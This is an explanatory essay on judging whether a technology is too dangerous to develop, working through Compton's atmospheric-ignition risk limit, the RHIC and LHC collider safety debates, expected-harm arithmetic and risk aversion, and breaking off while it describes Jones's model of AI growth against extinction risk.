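# Deciding whether a technology is too dangerous to develop: expected harm, irreversibility and the case for prohibition

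## What it means to call a technology too dangerous to develop

Calling a technology too dangerous to develop is a stronger claim than calling it dangerous. Aircraft and medicines are dangerous, and governments respond by certifying aircraft and testing medicines. Occasionally, scientists or officials argue that nobody should build a technology at all, because building it might lead to a catastrophe, meaning an outcome that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Biologists have argued this about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror-image versions of the molecules of natural life. AI researchers have argued it about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Each such argument combines an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is with a judgment about what likelihood people should accept. An early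 case, from the atomic bomb project of the Second World War, had both parts, and the estimate turned out to be less reliable than the judgment.

### Compton's three in a million

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to work out how a nuclear bomb might behave. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion releases energy, which would heat more air and fuse more nuclei, and the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to take a train east to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to confirm that no such runaway reaction would happen.

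Compton's famous risk threshold did not appear in print until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with him in *The American Weekly*. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, from Inside Science, reprints the passage. Compton told her that "he would not proceed with the project" if calculations showed a chance of more than about three in a million that the explosion would vaporize the Earth. Buck wrote that the figure came out slightly lower and the work continued.

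Under this limit, Compton would give up the bomb if the risk exceeded three in a million, whatever followed for the war, and would otherwise carry on. Buck also quotes him as preferring Nazi rule to the chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Read literally, that allows for no risk at all, whereas the limit allows for some, so the limit is better evidence of how much danger Compton thought the bomb was worth. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper mainly about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, infers that Compton really did regard a risk of that size as borderline acceptable in the Allied cause. Kent's reason is that Compton never corrected the article, although it made him look like a man who had gambled with everyone's future.

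Hans Bethe thought the figure had no basis. He led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and had made the first calculations on Teller's question. When a professor of radiation physics revived Buck's number in 1975, Bethe answered in a letter, quoted by Inside Science, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Kent asked him again in 2000, through an intermediary, and Bethe replied that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

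The physics behind this confidence was already in print. Bethe (1946) explained that the air or water around a bomb reaches roughly a million degrees, compared with about twenty million at the center of a star, where fusion still takes millions of years to use up its fuel. A bomb also heats only a small volume, and radiation drains energy from it much faster than fusion could replace it. He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but gave no probability. Such a margin compares the energy that reactions release with the energy that radiation carries off, and nobody can convert it into a probability. Kent finds the fuller analysis that Teller and two co-workers wrote up in 1946 convincing, but says that it too contains nothing from which to derive a risk figure.

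According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton when Compton spoke of a calculated chance "slightly less" than his limit. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Bethe's later remark that Compton invented the number, and Kent's point about the missing correction also counts against it. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which would make the limit nine times stricter.

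Bethe's "simply impossible" goes slightly further than the evidence of 1945. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not strictly exclude ignition before the first test. Measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. A careful person in 1945 might therefore have had some doubt, but no good way to quantify it.

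The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence, which he calls the Compton constant, as PC Gamer reports in *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The name is slightly inaccurate, because Tegmark is asking for an estimate, while Compton's three in a million was a limit to compare an estimate with. A decision requires both an estimate and a limit.

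### Hazard, probability and expected harm

A hazard is something capable of causing harm, such as a fusion reaction that could spread through the air. Probability measures how likely the harm is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Bethe complained that Compton had put a probability on something that was not a hazard.

Expected harm brings size and probability together: multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose the chance of igniting the atmosphere had stood exactly at Compton's limit. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the sum is

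0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900 deaths.

The figure of 6,900 deaths is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Either the atmosphere burns and everyone dies, or it does not and the fire kills nobody. The average lets us compare a tiny chance of an enormous loss with more familiar losses. It counts only the people alive at the time, so anyone who thinks the loss of all later generations also matters will get a far larger number.

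Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, good and bad, each multiplied by its probability. Expected harm is the part of that sum that covers the harms. For the bomb, the full sum would also count an earlier end to the war and a lower risk of Germany building one first as benefits. Nothing in Buck's article suggests that Compton calculated such a sum. He named a limit for the harm, and the benefits are reflected only in his willingness to tolerate any risk at all.

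### Four verdicts

If the calculation had come out above three in a million, Compton would have stopped the American project, but German physicists could have continued theirs. One developer's refusal differs from a rule that binds every developer, and such rules vary in strictness.

A prohibition bars everyone from developing the technology, with no date or condition for lifting the ban. A conditional moratorium also stops everyone, but it lapses when developers meet stated conditions, such as proof of safety. Managed development lets the work continue under limits, tests and safeguards. Bethe's position in 1946 was close to managed development, since he judged the existing bombs safe against ignition but insisted on a fresh, detailed analysis before anyone tested an improved design. Under unrestricted development, anyone may build the technology, subject only to the laws that apply to everything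 else.

A prohibition and a moratorium have the same effect at first, but they differ in what happens if the technology is convincingly proven safe. That proof ends a moratorium by its own terms, whereas under a prohibition it is only a reason to campaign for repeal. If no developer could ever meet a moratorium's conditions, it is effectively a prohibition, and it would be more honest to call it one.

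People also confuse a moratorium with managed development because both can require tests, but the requirement applies at different stages. Under managed development, a drug company may make a new compound and try it out under supervision, but may not sell it until the trials succeed. Under a moratorium, the company could not make the compound. For most products, the difference is one of cost and delay. It matters much more when the danger begins with making the technology or first trying it, because a test of the finished product may then come too late. An example would have been setting off a nuclear bomb to find out whether such bombs ignite the atmosphere.

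Public argument tends to blur these options. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, an episode in which Tegmark debates the policy writer Dean Ball, is subtitled "To Ban or Not to Ban?", but the debate also covers a moratorium, regulation and legal liability. Two people can agree that a technology is "too dangerous" and still want different laws, because the phrase always implies a comparison between options, and speakers rarely say which ones. An experiment with a deadly virus may be too dangerous to allow in any laboratory that wants to try it, but acceptable in a building designed to contain the virus. Someone who shows only that the experiment could cause a pandemic has made a case against unrestricted development. To justify prohibition, they must also show that safeguards would leave too much risk and that a moratorium with sensible conditions would be worse than a permanent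 ban. Advocates of bans do not always notice that they have skipped these steps. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide for the US nuclear regulator, write of acceptable-risk *decisions*, a helpful term because a decision requires options.

Textbooks divide the work behind such a decision into risk assessment and risk management, following terms that a committee of the US National Research Council set out in 1983 in the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how large a harm is. The committee, thinking mainly of cancer-causing chemicals, described four steps: finding out whether a substance can cause the harm (hazard identification), working out how the harm varies with the dose, measuring how much of the substance people encounter, and combining these into an overall estimate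 with its uncertainties. An assessment may end at the first step if it finds no harmful effect, which is roughly where Bethe thought the question of the atmosphere had ended. Risk management means deciding what to do, given the assessment and political, social, economic and engineering considerations. The committee held that this necessarily involves value judgments about which risks are acceptable and which costs of control are reasonable. Under this division, Bethe's calculation was assessment and Compton's limit was management. Philosophers of science dispute, however, whether assessors can keep value judgments out of their own part.

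### An invented example, and the steps

The science in real cases is often so disputed that the reasoning is hard to see, so a made-up case is useful alongside them. In this one, a new technology is either safe or dangerous, and nobody yet knows which. Building it brings a gain of 100 if it is safe, but causes a catastrophe, counted as a loss of 800, if it is dangerous.

| | Probability | Value if someone builds it | Value if nobody ever does |
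|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is safe | 90% | +100 | 0 |
| The technology is dangerous | 10% | −800 | 0 |

These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy and describe no actual technology. The units are arbitrary too, and what matters is that the loss is eight times the gain. Using zeros for a world without the technology assumes that such a world carries on as it is. Compton could not have assumed that in 1942, because Germany might build an atomic bomb.

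Compton's limit would rule this technology out immediately, because 10% is more than thirty thousand times three in a million. Someone who goes by expected value cannot answer so fast and has to do the sum. Going from figures like these to a defensible verdict takes seven steps:

1. Estimate the chance that the technology leads to a catastrophe, allowing for the possibility that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong.
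2. Multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results to get the expected harm.
3. Weigh that expected harm against the benefits people would lose by going without the technology.
4. Allow for irreversible steps, those whose effects nobody can undo, because waiting may keep open a choice that building would close.
5. Choose a decision rule, which might be to take the option with the highest expected value, to refuse any risk above a fixed limit as Compton did, or to act against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability.
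6. Check whether a ban would actually lower the risk, given that some developers may ignore it or move to a country that has none.
7. Turn the result into a recommendation that names one of the four verdicts and explains why it is better than the other three.

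## Estimating the chance of catastrophe and the expected harm

Physicists worked through the first two steps in public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at almost the speed of light. A letter in *Scientific American* that July raised the fear that the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions might make strangelets, specks of an unknown kind of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". The press took up the question anyway, as *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics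 laboratory near Geneva, wrote their own analysis. Both teams concluded that the collider was safe, and the dispute that followed was about whether their numbers supported that conclusion.

### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

Atomic nuclei are made of protons and neutrons, which are made of two kinds of smaller particles, up quarks and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark, and some theorists have speculated that it would be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, and nobody has ever found one.

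*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), the revised Brookhaven report, describes how a "killer strangelet" would work. It would need a negative electric charge and would have to come to rest in ordinary matter. There it would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb some of its protons and neutrons, releasing energy. This would make the strangelet positive, so it would repel other nuclei. But if strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, the strangelet would capture electrons until it was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. It would grow faster as it got larger. In the CERN analysis, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculate that at about a third of a billionth of a gram it would be heavy enough to sink to the center of the Earth. The result would be a ball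 of strange matter about 100 meters in radius with roughly the mass of the planet.

This could happen only if strange matter is stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) last long enough to do harm, its most stable form has a negative charge, and colliding nuclei can make it. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. Most models give strangelets a positive charge, and a positive strangelet would collect a cloud of electrons and sit harmlessly in the material where it landed. Collisions are also far too hot to make something so loosely bound, which physicists compare to making an ice cube in a furnace. Using a simple model of how particles clump together after a collision, the team calculated that about one in 10^46 collisions would produce a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in its planned ten years, so the chance of producing one was about 2 × 10^-35,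 and the team thought the model greatly overestimated strangelet production.

A figure like that settles the question only if the model behind it can be fully trusted. Physicists have a well-tested theory of quarks, but they cannot solve its equations for anything as complicated as a strangelet, so both teams looked for evidence that relied less on theory.

### What the Moon and the stars can rule out

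Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei such as iron. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them and its soil contains iron, so nature has been running a version of the experiment there for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues put the number of lunar collisions between iron nuclei, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, at about 10^28. Most strangelets made this way would be moving so fast that they would break up in the soil before they stopped, and allowing for this leaves the equivalent of about 10^22 useful trials. If each trial had a chance *q* of starting the runaway process, the expected number of runaways would be 10^22 × *q*. The Moon is still there, so that number is unlikely to be much above one, and *q* is unlikely to be much above 10^-22. For RHIC's whole run, this gives

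2 × 10^11 collisions × 10^-22 = 2 × 10^-11,

or 2 in 100 billion.

The upper bound on the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on which natural collisions count as comparable to those at Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). RHIC would collide gold nuclei, which are much heavier than iron nuclei, at higher energies. Cosmic rays that match either feature are rarer, and those that match both are so rare that the bound rises to 1 and no longer rules anything out.

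Dar and colleagues found a further gap. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary nucleus throws the debris forward at nearly the speed of light, whereas two beams that collide head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest. If strangelets form only at the slow center of a collision, every strangelet made on the Moon would have broken up, while one made at Brookhaven could survive. The CERN team therefore turned to rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a new star, then consume the star in an explosion much like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and strangelets could not be causing many of them without contradicting what is known about the rest. That limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to about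 10^-19 per collision, or 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly for an explosion, the limit would be a hundred times weaker.

This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest and start growing at Brookhaven, but in space it would decay long before it became part of a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, discussed loopholes in both sets of bounds, while accepting that these loopholes did not affect the theoretical case for safety. Jaffe and colleagues conceded the gaps but objected that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. They added that the assumptions needed to escape the bounds would not make a dangerous strangelet at RHIC any more likely. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes the gaps as evidence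 of danger, but it relies on the theory that the bounds were supposed to support.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe over ten years | The same bound in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron nuclei, lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei, lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron nuclei, RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei, RHIC's energy | no bound | no bound |
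| Supernovae: stars explode | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovae: stars consumed slowly | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

The last column multiplies each bound by six billion, roughly the number of people alive at the time.

These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. If a doctor gives a drug to a hundred patients and none die, the death rate is probably below about 3%. It would be wrong to report that the drug kills 3% of patients, since the true rate may be zero. Similarly, the Moon's survival rules out a large risk but doesn't show whether the risk is small or zero. Kent, whose criticism of the collider assessments began the argument about expected deaths, stresses that the risk from RHIC was exactly zero if current theory is correct.

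The bounds are also less firm than they look. If the risk equaled the stated bound, the expected number of runaways on the Moon would be one, and the chance of having had none would be about 37%, so the Moon's survival would not be very surprising. Bounds with 95% confidence would be about three times weaker.

### Kent's conversion into expected deaths

To judge whether a bound on a risk is low enough, Kent proposes assuming that the risk is as high as the bound allows and asking whether one would still go ahead. If not, the bound alone is not enough reassurance, although other arguments may provide the rest.

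Kent applied this test to the CERN team's main result, a chance of 2 in 100 million. Multiplied by six billion people, that comes to 120 expected deaths, though it is about the same as an average American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which few people worry about. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, for example through a radiation leak, and guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten. Anyone who thinks a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the same expected number of certain deaths should then reject a risk of 2 in 100 million. The Brookhaven team's weakest numerical bound, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths.

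Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN team, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He had a point, because the product is not a forecast and nobody had reason to expect 120 deaths. But his objection doesn't answer Kent, who was testing whether the bound could justify the experiment without help from theory, as the physicists had presented it. Dar and colleagues had written that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their bound is 2 in a billion per year, which allows an expected total of one catastrophe over 500 million years. The bound is therefore compatible with such a run probably destroying the Earth.

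The first version of the Brookhaven report contained similar mistakes. According to Kent, it described bounds as high as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and said the CERN figure was a hundred million times lower than safety required. A risk a hundred million times larger than 2 in 100 million would mean near-certain destruction within a few years. Kent later guessed at how the physicists went wrong. They had shown that if RHIC were almost sure to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have made ten thousand or more killer strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. This rules out a nearly certain catastrophe, but not a 1 in 10,000 chance of one, because at that chance the expected number of killer strangelets on the Moon falls to one.

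After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven team withdrew the reassuring words. In the revised version, Jaffe and colleagues write that they "do not attempt to decide" what upper limit would be acceptable, and that they rely on the theoretical arguments. In the National Academies' terms, they assessed the risk and left risk management to others. That is a reasonable position for four physicists, but Kent knew of no sign that anyone else had taken up risk management. Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

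### How low would be low enough?

Kent looked for a standard in the rules for radioactive waste. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of waste sites to keep reducing risks until the people most exposed faced less than a one in a million chance per year of serious harm. A typical accident of this kind might kill about five people, so the expected harm is 0.000001 × 5, or five millionths of a death per year. For a catastrophe that kills six billion people, the same expected harm corresponds to a probability of about 8 × 10^-16 per year, which Kent rounds to 10^-15. The CERN team's main bound is about two million times higher than that, and Compton's figure of three in a million, for a single test, is higher still.

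Kent's figure for six billion people follows from the British rule for five only if the total number of deaths matters as well as the risk to each individual, so that a hazard to more people must be proportionally less likely. A regulator concerned only with individual risk would have no reason to tighten the rule, since each person would face a one-in-a-million risk either way. Most people presumably do think the total matters when all of humanity is at risk, but the British rule does not establish that.

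All this counts only people now alive. To include later generations, Kent supposed that ten billion people, each living a hundred years, might inhabit the Earth for another billion years. Their number would be

10^10 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years = 10^17 lives,

about ten million times as many as live today. An equally strict limit would then be 10^-22 per year. Kent called the calculation crude and conceded that it is hard to say who bears the loss when future people never exist. For readers in doubt, Kent suggested comparing a disaster that kills everyone with one that kills almost everyone and leaves the planet habitable. The immediate deaths are nearly the same, so anyone who finds the first far worse must be placing a high value on future lives.

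Kent collected several objections to these limits. One is that they ignore benefits and so must be too cautious, since nobody takes a risk without some benefit. Kent thought this partly fair. New physics might lead to discoveries that save many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10^-15, although unforeseen discoveries can also do harm. But the objection does not apply to the comparison with 120 certain deaths, because people who would reject RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people have already taken its benefits into account. The physicists had also claimed that the risk was negligible, which benefits cannot show even if they make the risk worth running.

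Another objection is that nobody could meet such limits, and that a society which tried would have to stop much more than collider experiments. Kent answered "Maybe", but added that nobody had seriously tried. He thought Brookhaven could probably have lowered its bounds a long way with more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments. If the policy proved impossible to apply consistently, it should be reconsidered then. His reply works better for RHIC than for most new technologies. Physicists can draw on billions of years of natural collisions, but most new technologies have no such record, so requiring a bound of 10^-15 would amount to prohibiting them.

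Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid wipes out humanity, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent saw no reason why one danger should make another acceptable. Everyone alive will die within about 120 years, yet nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year because the extra deaths hardly show in the statistics.

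### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

The same questions arose at CERN about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine that was nearly complete in 2008. CERN's management commissioned a review from five physicists, four of them from its own theory division. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) begins with cosmic rays, as the RHIC teams did. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to running the LHC's whole program about a hundred thousand times. Including the cosmic rays that have struck all the stars in the visible universe raises the total to 10^31 programs.

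Here too, products of natural collisions move fast and those of a collider may not. For black holes, the review therefore stacks several arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it fail:

- Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make black holes at all. They become possible only in speculative theories with extra dimensions of space.
- Any that did form should vanish at once by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking predicted. Nobody has observed this radiation directly, but basic quantum theory separately implies that an object made from colliding quarks can decay back into such particles.
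- If black holes were stable nonetheless, most would carry an electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both are still here.
- If they were stable and also neutral, then with seven or more dimensions of space and time they would grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years. With five or six they could grow fast, but cosmic rays would then have destroyed the very dense stars known as white dwarfs and neutron stars, which astronomers can still see.

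On strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use data from RHIC itself. Its collisions had behaved like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, as the theory behind the earlier reassurance predicted, and conditions at the LHC would be even less favourable for making strangelets. These data strengthened the evidence, although Brookhaven obtained them by running the disputed experiment. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) later applied the same style of analysis, including the use of white dwarfs, to a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC.

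The 2008 review concludes that there is "no basis for any concerns". Its conclusions don't give a probability of disaster or a limit to compare it with. This avoids the mistakes of 1999 but leaves readers to decide how sure "no basis" is. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the review's five authors, mentioned a probability of less than 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford, according to Johnson (2017) in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*.

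### When the argument itself may be wrong

Nobody should be that confident in a chain of human reasoning, however good the physics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this worry into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. What the public needs is the probability all told. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the two are related by

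P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first product covers the case in which the argument holds, and the second the case in which it fails.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Then

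P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about 1 in a million. The total is a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The formula applies equally to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible. Bethe's "simply impossible" sets the first product to zero and leaves the second as it was.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw does not seem too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. They understood the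 underlying theory, but their model of the bomb was too narrow. Ord and colleagues recommend checking theory, model and calculation separately, since any one of them can be wrong when the others are right.

The supernova argument of Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the yearly risk it was supposed to establish.

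In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out an actual flaw in treating the Earth's long survival as evidence that catastrophes are rare. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so every observer would look back on a lucky history even if catastrophes were common. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence. The survival of distant stars is better evidence, since astronomers could have watched them explode. The problem is worst for another scenario that the collider reports considered, in which a collision tips empty space into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, because nobody could see it coming or live to count how often it happens. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument by using the date at which the Earth formed, and arrived at an upper bound of 10^-12 per year for accelerators.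 In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the repair fails because, if catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving long enough to produce observers is the same whenever it formed. The correction may therefore have introduced a second flaw, which lends some support to Ord and colleagues' view of how often arguments go wrong.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC, with an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a world population of 6.5 billion. To stay within that limit, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without an argument for it. They praised the use of several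 arguments about black holes, because the others could still hold if one was flawed. This helps only to the extent that the arguments are independent, and Kent had already noted that the RHIC bounds relied on some of the same theory as the arguments they were meant to support.

The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest term to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. The worked example used 1 in 1,000, but nothing supports that number. If it were 1 in a trillion, the correction would become negligible and the total would stay at 1 in a billion. A physicist could well argue for something nearer the second figure, since a mistake in a calculation about supernovae doesn't make strangelets negatively charged or easy to produce. The formula therefore shows that a tiny probability in a safety report is incomplete until someone has also explained why the world would probably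 be safe even if the report were wrong, but it doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous.

They also considered the objection that the method would make even harmless acts look dangerous, because nobody can exclude that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders differ because physicists had described a mechanism, though an improbable one. The method also applies to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% still raises the total to about 1 in 10 million.

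Correcting for the chance that the argument is wrong hardly changes the estimate of a larger risk. In the invented example, the technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the argument behind that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of danger is 50%. The corrected probability is 10.04%, so how well supported the 10% estimate is matters more than the correction.

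### Is one chance in a million of a million deaths as bad as one death?

Expected harm treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death, since 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1. Kent thought the gamble was at least as bad as the certain death and probably worse. His reason was the same one that leads people to buy insurance, which is that they will pay more than their average loss to avoid a ruinous one. Economists call this risk aversion. Applied to deaths, it means that a disaster that kills twice as many people is more than twice as bad, so 120 expected deaths would understate how bad a 2 in 100 million chance of extinction is.

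Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that this attitude conflicts with another that many people share, a preference for spreading risks evenly. A two-person case, which Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, also use, is enough to see why. A planner can protect one person completely and leave the other to die, or give each an even chance of survival. The first plan always causes one death. Under the second, if the two fates are independent, there is a one in four chance that both die, a one in four chance that neither does, and an even chance of exactly one death. Let D1 be the badness of one death and D2 the badness of two. A planner who prefers the even split must hold that

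¼ × D2 + ½ × D1 < D1, and therefore D2 < 2 × D1.

Two deaths must be less than twice as bad as one. Risk aversion requires them to be more than twice as bad, so a planner who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths cannot have both attitudes.

This seems to be a problem for Kent, but it depends on the two people's fates being independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, consider this assumption a serious limitation, because real catastrophes kill people together. The planner in the example could also toss a coin to decide who gets the one protected place. Each person would then have an even chance and exactly one would die, so treating them fairly would not make it more likely that both die. Planners often do not know how the fates are linked, and Blanchet and colleagues prove that in that case a more equal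 division of risk always widens the range of possible death tolls.

The conflict hardly arises with a collider. If one person among a million is certain to die, but nobody knows who, each person's risk is one in a million. Each person's risk is the same if there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them die, so a wish to treat people equally gives no reason to prefer either case. Keeney's result still matters to the wider argument. Ord and colleagues say they can sidestep the dispute over risk aversion because a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss on either view. That is true for risk-averse and risk-neutral people, but Keeney showed that a respectable concern for fairness can lead to a third view, on which the badness of a death toll grows more slowly than the number of deaths.

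Evidence about what people prefer is mixed. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to choose between one certain death and independent risks to many, and a majority favored the certain death, as risk aversion predicts. Rheinberger and Treich's review of the later studies, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophes than for it. Feelings may also be a poor guide to the largest disasters. In four experiments in *The Risks We Dread* (2012), people were more afraid of a disease, accident or earthquake that would kill 100 people in their town than of one that would kill 10, but no more afraid of one that would kill 1,000.

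Kent's figure of 120 expected deaths is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Risk aversion is one reason to treat the death of everyone as more than proportionally worse than the deaths of fewer people. Another is that extinction also prevents all later generations, a loss that a risk-neutral person can count directly. Adding a margin for risk aversion on top of that loss may count the same thing twice. In the invented example, the loss of 800 is meant to include everything that makes the catastrophe bad, so its expected harm is 10% of 800, or 80.

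## Weighing expected harm against expected benefit

The hypothetical technology has an expected harm of 80, which is a reason to reject it only if the expected benefit is smaller. It has a 90% chance of producing a gain of 100, so its expected benefit is 90. Building it has an expected value of 90 − 80 = +10, so anyone who goes by expected value would build it, but the margin is small.

### The break-even probability

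Write *p* for the chance of catastrophe, *B* for the gain if the technology is safe and *L* for the loss if it is dangerous. Building is better than not building when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*.

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability, which is

*p* = *B* / (*B* + *L*).

In the example, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 100/900, or 11.1%, only 1.1 percentage points above the estimate of 10%. At 12%, the expected value of building is 88 − 96 = −8, so not building is the better choice. Each extra percentage point of danger lowers the expected value by 9 units, 1 from lost gain and 8 from added loss. Errors in the values can also change the result. If the catastrophe is a loss of 900 instead of 800, building has no advantage even at 10%.

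For a technology with no track record, nobody can tell a 10% danger from a 12% one, so the sum can't firmly settle whether to build it when the estimate is this close to break-even. It is much more useful when the estimate is further away. Building would be worth +91 at a 1% danger and −350 at 50%, so even a large error in the estimate would not change the decision.

*B* and *L* both measure a change from the world without the technology, so benefits that people could get some other way do not count in favor of taking the risk. Suppose a safer substitute could supply 40 of the 100 units of gain. Going without the technology is then worth 40, the extra gain from building it is only 60, and the loss from a catastrophe rises to 840. The break-even probability falls to 60/900, or 6.7%, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is too high.

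### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023) examines how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth from advanced AI. In the simpler of its two models, people choose how many years to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by about 10%, compared with the 2% a year that the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. Each year also carries a fixed chance that everyone dies. Jones tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up".

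To compare deaths with growth, Jones needs a common unit. A typical figure for the value of a year of life in the United States is $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth.

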